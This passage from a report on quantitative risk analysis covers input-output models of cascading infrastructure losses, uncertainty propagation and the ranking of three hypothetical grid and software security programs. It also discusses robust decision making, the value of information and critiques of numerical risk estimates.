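Every sector has an equation like this, and the analyst solves them together. Suppose an attack removes 20% of a country's electricity supply. Telecoms lose 0.6 percentage points of output for each point that electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.1 points for each point that telecoms lose. Banks lose 0.2 points for each point lost in electricity and 0.5 points for each point lost in telecoms.

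*electricity = 20% + 0.1 × telecoms*

*telecoms = 0.6 × electricity*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 20% ÷ 0.94, so electricity loses 21.3% of its output. Telecoms then lose 12.8%, and banks lose 0.2 × 21.3% + 0.5 × 12.8% = 10.6%. If electricity and telecoms each normally produce $1 billion a day and banks produce $3 billion, the attack costs about $660 million a day, of which $200 million is direct damage.

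The model can also estimate the value of hardening places the attackers never touch. If more batteries and generators at telephone exchanges halved the telecoms sector's dependence on electricity, the total loss would fall by about $175 million a day. Banks' losses would fall by about $103 million and telecoms companies' by only $66 million. Telecoms companies would therefore buy too little backup power if they considered only their own losses.

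*Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, applies a related method to a British scenario. A hostile state recruits a disgruntled subcontractor, who plants devices in 65 electricity substations in south-east England. Over three weeks, rolling blackouts leave 9 million customers without power half the time. The paper uses a model of the physical connections between infrastructures to estimate how far the failures spread, and an input-output model to estimate the cost to each sector. The estimated direct loss is £7.2 billion and the indirect loss is £4.4 billion. Financial services lose the most, £1.3 billion.

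In a third model, which covers the whole economy, national output falls by £49 billion over five years, more than four times the combined sector losses. Most of the additional loss comes after the power is back, as consumers and businesses cut their spending. This part is the least certain, because it depends on how people react to an unprecedented event. GovAI's grid report implies a cost of about $140 per person for each day without power. At that rate, the blackouts would cost about $13 billion if each customer were one person and $30 billion if each were a typical household. The sector losses, about $17 billion at 2016 exchange rates, fall within that range, but the £49 billion loss of output, about $71 billion, is far above it.

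Kelly and colleagues call the scenario a stress test and consider an attack on this scale improbable, but the scenario is useful for break-even analysis. Using the estimate of £11.6 billion in sector losses, a £10 million yearly program to monitor substations would have to cut the chance of the attack by 0.09 percentage points to pay for itself. Using the £49 billion estimate, a cut of 0.02 points would be enough. The choice of economic model therefore changes the required reduction by a factor of about four.

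Critics of input-output models object first that analysts usually estimate how much sectors depend on each other from what they buy from each other, and spending is a poor guide to dependence. A bank may spend well under 1% of its budget on electricity and still be unable to open without it. A model based on purchases would give that dependence almost no weight, which could badly understate the harm from a short, complete outage.

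The fixed proportions can also overstate the harm from a long disruption. Firms find other suppliers, use up stocks and make up lost production later, and the basic equations leave all of this out. In the harshest Cambridge variant, about twice as many substations are affected for four times as long, and sector losses are about seven times as large, close to the roughly eightfold increase that simple proportion would give. Twelve weeks of blackouts would probably not cost exactly four times as much as three weeks. The cost might be lower if businesses adapted after the first month, or higher if many closed for good.

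A single dependence figure also can't describe how the effects of an outage change with its length. If telephone masts have batteries that last eight hours, a four-hour blackout does them almost no harm, but a two-day blackout stops most of them. Instead of relying on a single figure, operators can cut the mains supply to a sample of sites during a planned exercise and time how long each one keeps working.

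## Ranking options when the estimates span orders of magnitude

An analyst estimates how much catastrophic loss a program averts by multiplying several numbers. Many of the numbers in earlier sections could be wrong by a factor of three or more, and these errors multiply too. But some of the errors cancel when the analyst only compares two programs, so a ranking can be much more reliable than the estimates behind it.

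### How errors multiply and cancel

Suppose an estimate is the product of four independent inputs, and the analyst's 90% range for each spans a factor of ten, as it might for a yearly chance of attack between 0.1% and 1%. The product would be 10,000 times as large with all four inputs at the top of their ranges as with all four at the bottom. Such extremes are very unlikely, because some inputs will usually be higher than expected and others lower. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, the width of the product's 90% range, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the inputs' widths. Here that is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

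*width of the product = √(sum of the squared widths of the inputs)*

Width is measured in powers of ten, so a tenfold range has a width of 1. The product of four such inputs has a width of √4 = 2, or a hundredfold range. Better data on one input does little to narrow that range. Narrowing one of the four from a tenfold range to a twofold range only reduces the range of the product from 100-fold to about 57-fold.

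Suppose two programs protect the same power grid, and their estimates share three of the four inputs, such as the chance of an attack, the uplift from AI and the harm from a blackout. If the harm turns out to be double the expected amount, both programs double in value and their ratio stays the same. Only the programs' own effects make the ratio uncertain. If each input has a tenfold range, the ratio has a width of √2 orders of magnitude, or about a 26-fold range. If the programs shared no inputs, all eight would add uncertainty and the range would be about 670-fold.

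When two programs' estimates share inputs, a lead of a given size is stronger evidence that the leading program is better. If one program's central estimate is three times the other's, it has about an 87% chance of being better when the estimates share three inputs, and about 71% when they share none. A Monte Carlo simulation captures this difference only if it draws each shared input once per run and uses the same value for both programs.

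*Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (Fielder, König and colleagues, 2017) tested whether recommendations still hold when the inputs contain errors. The software chose among ten controls to protect a small company against 13 types of weakness, at five budget levels, with uncertainty in the inputs ranging from 0 to 25%. The first control was in every recommended plan and the third was in every plan shown, while the less important choices changed. With a budget of 10 units, for example, the plan included the ninth control when uncertainty was low and replaced it with the seventh or tenth when uncertainty was high. Average damage, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed little. At the three largest budgets, it never differed by more than one point between the plans with and without uncertainty.

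That is encouraging for a company choosing everyday controls, but it isn't evidence about catastrophic risk, where an input can be wrong by 300% rather than 25%.

### Three programs with the same budget

The following hypothetical comparison uses only assumed inputs because real figures for these programs mostly don't exist. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of language models as security advisers, notes that accurate estimates of attackers' capability, potential losses and the effect of controls are often unavailable.

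A funder has $10 million a year to spend on one of these programs:

- The utilities program pays for faster patching and stronger login security at many small electricity utilities.
- The spares program buys spare transformers and trains grid staff to run substations by hand.
- The component program finds and repairs flaws in one piece of open-source software that thousands of companies use.

The utilities and spares programs both address a blackout that causes at least $10 billion of harm. The component program addresses an attack that reaches many of the software's users at once. The table gives low, central and high values, with the low and high marking a 90% range.

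| Assumed input | Utilities | Spares | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the event | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.9% | the same | 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.8% |
| Harm from the event, in billions | $10 / $30 / $90 | the same | $10 / $20 / $40 |
| Share of the loss removed if attackers don't adapt | 4 / 12 / 36% | 5 / 15 / 45% | 6% or 54% |
| Share of that benefit left after displacement and shared failure | 25 / 40 / 64% | 64 / 80 / 100% | 31 / 50 / 80% |

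The component's effect is 54% if the software has few serious flaws and 6% if it has very many, since repairs help much less in the second case. The analyst considers the two cases equally likely, so the average effect is 30%.

The last row differs most between programs. The utilities program keeps only 40% of its benefit because attackers may switch to another utility or come in through a shared supplier. The spares program keeps 80%, since its main weakness is that one attack could destroy more transformers than the program has in stock. Attackers who can no longer exploit the component can look for another that is just as widely used.

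For the spares program, the central values multiply as follows.

*0.3% × $30 billion × 15% × 80% = $10.8 million a year, or $1.08 per dollar spent*

The next table gives the catastrophic loss averted per dollar for all three, assuming that every input except the component's two-valued one is lognormal.

| Program | Low | Median | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | $0.06 | $0.43 | $3.07 | $0.88 |
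| Spares | $0.16 | $1.08 | $7.34 | $2.13 |
| Component | $0.12 | $1.08 | $9.51 | $2.56 |

The averages are about double the medians or more, for the same reason as in the FAIR example.

Each range spans a factor of 46 to 78, so nobody should quote any of these figures as the value of a program. Some of the ranking is still fairly firm. The spares program has an 82% chance of beating the utilities program, because both estimates use the same blackout probability and harm. The component program has the same median lead over the utilities program, a factor of 2.5, but only a 68% chance of beating it, because their estimates share no inputs. The spares and component programs each have an even chance of beating the other.

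### What would reverse the order

On average, the component program averts 20% more than the spares program. A small change to any of several assumptions would reverse that:

- The component program is ahead as long as the chance that the software has few serious flaws is above 39%. The analyst put it at 50%.
- The average yearly chance of a blackout, allowing for the long upper tail, is about 0.37%. Spares win if it is above 0.45%.
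- The component program keeps an average of 52% of its benefit after displacement. Spares win if it keeps less than 43%.

The experts in the worm survey disagreed with one another by far more than this, so the order of these two programs is unsettled.

The ranking of spares above utilities is much harder to reverse. Changing the estimated chance of a blackout or its harm would not reverse it. Patching and login security would have to remove about 36% of the blackout risk before displacement, which is at the very top of the analyst's range, compared with an average of 15% in the assumptions. Someone who thinks AI makes a blackout ten times as likely as the table assumes should spend more on both but still prefer the spares.

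The ranking also depends on which losses the funder counts. If the utilities program also prevented $20 million a year of routine loss and the others prevented none, it would avert $2.88 in total losses per dollar spent and rank first.

### Highest expected value and break-even

The simplest rule is to choose the program with the highest average, which puts the whole $10 million into the component. This is the right rule for a funder who cares about total expected loss and makes many such choices, since overestimates and underestimates tend to offset each other over time. But the component's lead comes from the upper part of its range. The medians are tied, and a funder who makes this choice only once might reasonably want more than an even chance of choosing the better program.

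Break-even analysis is less demanding for the analyst. It divides a program's cost by the harm to find the risk reduction the program needs. With average inputs, blackouts cost an expected $141 million a year, so a $10 million program has to remove about 7% of that loss to break even. The spares program removes an average of 15%, which is more than enough. The utilities program removes an average of 6% after displacement, so it falls short unless its routine savings make up the difference. The component program has to remove about 6% of the expected loss it addresses, and it removes an average of 16%.

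So both the spares and the component programs pass the break-even test, but together they cost twice the budget, and the test can't be used to choose between them. Break-even analysis is better suited to decisions such as whether a legislature should enlarge the budget. For that, people only have to agree that the yearly chance of a blackout is above 0.18%, the point at which the spares program pays for itself.

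### Robust decision making

Some disagreements are too basic to settle by averaging. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) use the term deep uncertainty for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model connects actions to consequences. Their method, robust decision making, was developed at RAND and tests a plan by running a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then looking for the conditions that separate the plan's successes from its failures. The decision-makers revise the plan to cope with those conditions and repeat the process until it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures.

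A water agency in Southern California tried this on its 25-year plan. The plan cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Statistical analysis traced most of these failures to three conditions that did harm only in combination: less rain, less of it seeping into the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. The agency therefore didn't need to settle disagreements about the other inputs. The number of costly futures fell to about 30 when the simulated plan kept the same early investments but had the agency check supply against demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large.

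In a second case, the method reversed an official estimate. After the September 11 attacks, the US government guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, which it did. The analysts varied 17 inputs and found that two largely decided whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money: the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterward anyway. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about compensation would have given the opposite answer.

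*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to a problem closer to this one, choosing the mix of munitions that a military should buy.

A very small version of the analysis for the three programs varies only the two inputs that matter most, the number of flaws in the component and the chance of a blackout, and keeps the rest at their averages. The table shows the catastrophic loss averted per dollar.

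| Assumed future | All on component | All on spares | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few flaws, blackout chance 0.1% | $4.61 | $0.57 | $2.59 |
| Few flaws, blackout chance 0.9% | $4.61 | $5.11 | $4.86 |
| Many flaws, blackout chance 0.1% | $0.51 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Many flaws, blackout chance 0.9% | $0.51 | $5.11 | $2.81 |

The utilities program is never the best choice in these futures. Spending everything on the component can leave the funder as much as $4.60 per dollar short of the best choice, and spending everything on spares can leave it as much as $4.04 short. Splitting the money cuts the largest shortfall to $2.30. Robust decision making would therefore favor the split, probably with a plan to move money once the funder learns more about the component.

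This approach doesn't entirely avoid probabilities. Spares come out ahead in three of the four futures, but an analyst could change that count by adding futures with few flaws. A blackout chance of 0.9% is at the top of the assumed range and 0.1% is at the bottom, so giving the rows equal attention is itself a judgment about how seriously to take each. The real method uses many more futures, which makes the choice of futures less arbitrary but doesn't remove it. The main advantage of the approach here is that funders who expect frequent blackouts and funders who don't can both see why half the money should go to spares.

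### A portfolio with diminishing returns

The table of futures assumes that half the money buys half the benefit. Usually it buys more than half, because a program funds its best opportunities first. If each program's benefit grows with the square root of its spending, the first $5 million buys 71% of what $10 million would. The funder should then divide the money so that the last dollar in each program averts the same loss.

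| Program | Share of the $10 million | Loss averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Component | $5.5 million | $19.0 million |
| Spares | $3.8 million | $13.2 million |
| Utilities | $0.7 million | $2.2 million |

Splitting the money averts a total of $34.4 million a year, compared with $25.6 million if everything goes to the component. With that split, the next dollar would avert about $1.72 in any of the three. Splitting therefore helps even a funder who cares only about the average.

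The $0.7 million for the utilities comes from the square-root curve, which makes the first dollar of any program extremely valuable. A program that small might spend most of its money on staff and paperwork. The funder should probably drop it and divide the money between the other two, which would reduce the total by only about $1 million.

Programs can also change one another's value. A research summary from the American Economic Association gives the example of a society considering an asteroid defense when a separate project ends the threat of catastrophic climate change. The defense is just as hard to build, but society is somewhat less willing to pay for it because the background risk is lower. This effect depends on losses large enough to change how much risk a whole society can bear, so it is probably small for a $10 billion event in a large economy. Overlap is a more practical concern.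 If the small utilities also run the component, repairing it would prevent some blackouts, so the spares would remove less risk. The analyst should estimate the spares program again after deciding on the repair.

### What a test is worth

The funder could learn something about the number of flaws in the component within weeks, which is unusual among these inputs. The test described earlier would provide this evidence by comparing the flaws that two AI models find in separate searches.

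The value of such a test is the improvement in the decision that follows from it. If the test always gave the right answer and the funder had to put all $10 million in one program, the calculation would be:

- Without the test, the funder chooses the component and averts an average of $25.6 million a year.
- If the test finds few flaws, the funder chooses the component and averts $46.1 million.
- If the test finds many flaws, the component would avert only $5.1 million, so the funder chooses spares and averts $21.3 million.

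The two results are equally likely, so the funder with a test averts an average of $33.7 million, a gain of $8.1 million a year.

The most the funder should pay is less than that, because money spent on the test can't also buy hardening. Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) addresses this in a framework for global catastrophic risks such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war. Under his rule, research is worth buying until its price brings the risk reduction per dollar of total cost down to that of the best option without research. The rule works in units of risk, so the analyst doesn't have to put a dollar value on a life. Here, spending $10 million without the test averts $25.6 million, or $2.56 per dollar. Averting $33.7 million with the test would match that ratio at a total cost of $13.2 million, so the test is worth up to $3.2 million.

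As Barrett says, the value of perfect information is an upper limit, and a real test would be worth less. If this test were right 80% of the time, the gain would fall to $4.0 million a year, and the most worth paying for the test would fall to about $1.6 million. If it were right less than about 61% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the component would stay ahead even after a result of "many flaws". A test that cost $500,000 and was right 80% of the time would clearly be worth buying, even if the choice of program lasted only one year.

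Learning the exact yearly chance of a blackout would be worth $4.2 million a year in this choice, about half as much as learning the number of flaws, and no test could determine that chance. Learning it would be worth nothing to a funder choosing only between spares and utilities, because the chance of a blackout affects both equally. Research on threat levels may still be worthwhile for deciding the total budget.

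A funder who has already split the money also gains less from the test. With the square-root returns, a perfect test is worth $3.1 million a year instead of $8.1 million, because the split already protects against the worst mistake.

### The case against putting a number on it

Some critics would reject this whole exercise, partly because it gives a false sense of precision. A busy official may remember the averages of $2.56 and $2.13 and forget that each range spans a factor of about 50 or more. The data behind real estimates can also be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports, a major source for baselines, may overstate some threats to drive demand. SaferAI's own team advised against using its exact figures for decisions.

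Another objection is that nobody knows enough even to choose the ranges. A 90% range of 0.1% to 0.9% for a blackout that has never happened is a confident claim. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the pursuit of predictions "can prove counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems of this kind. It can make people overconfident in a single forecast, or lead them to argue about the forecast instead of improving the plan.

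The most practical objection is that people with a stake in the answer can choose the inputs. Suppose the managers of the utilities program raise each of its four inputs by 50%. Every new value is well within its range, so no reviewer could call any of them unreasonable. But together the changes raise the program's average about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), from $0.88 to $4.45 per dollar, which puts it far ahead of the others.

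The usual reply is that a committee still relies on an estimate when it refuses to write one down. If it gives the whole $10 million to the utilities program to prevent catastrophes, it is acting as though that program were the best of the three. Given the other assumptions here, the program is the best only if patching and login security remove more than about 44% of the blackout risk before displacement. Few members would defend that figure if they saw it. Unless the figure is written down, nobody can check it against the insurance data or notice that two members mean different things by a "serious" threat.

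The common substitute for numbers is a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low for likelihood and for impact. Jackson and colleagues point out that such ratings depend heavily on subjective interpretation and can't show small changes. Both events here have a central estimate of likelihood below 1% a year and would cause at least $10 billion of harm, so all three programs would probably fall in the same box on the chart.

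In nuclear power, a ranking of accident causes was useful even though the probabilities were in dispute. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first study to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents. The study found that small failures contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked its figures, and in 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with small failures.

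The reply is less convincing about deference. A number can carry more weight in a meeting than an engineer's well-founded doubt because it is a number, and a model leaves out whatever its builder didn't think of. Manipulation is easier to deal with. If the funder sets the chance of a blackout and its harm for every applicant, the managers of the utilities program can inflate only the two inputs that describe their own work. Raising both by 50% multiplies the program's average by 2.25, to $1.98, which is still below the $2.13 for spares.

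The objection from deep uncertainty concerns how to use estimates more than whether to make them. Robust decision making also relies on models, and runs them far more often than a conventional analysis does. Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* proposes keeping benefit-cost analysis, but using it to find which combinations of views affect the ranking of the options. Analysts would then look for actions that hold up under most of those combinations.

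A funder could do this with a one-page summary for each decision that lists the programs in order, the probability that each beats the next, and the assumption that would most easily reverse that order. For the three programs, the summary would show an 82% probability that spares beat utilities, and would list spares and the component as tied until someone runs the test.
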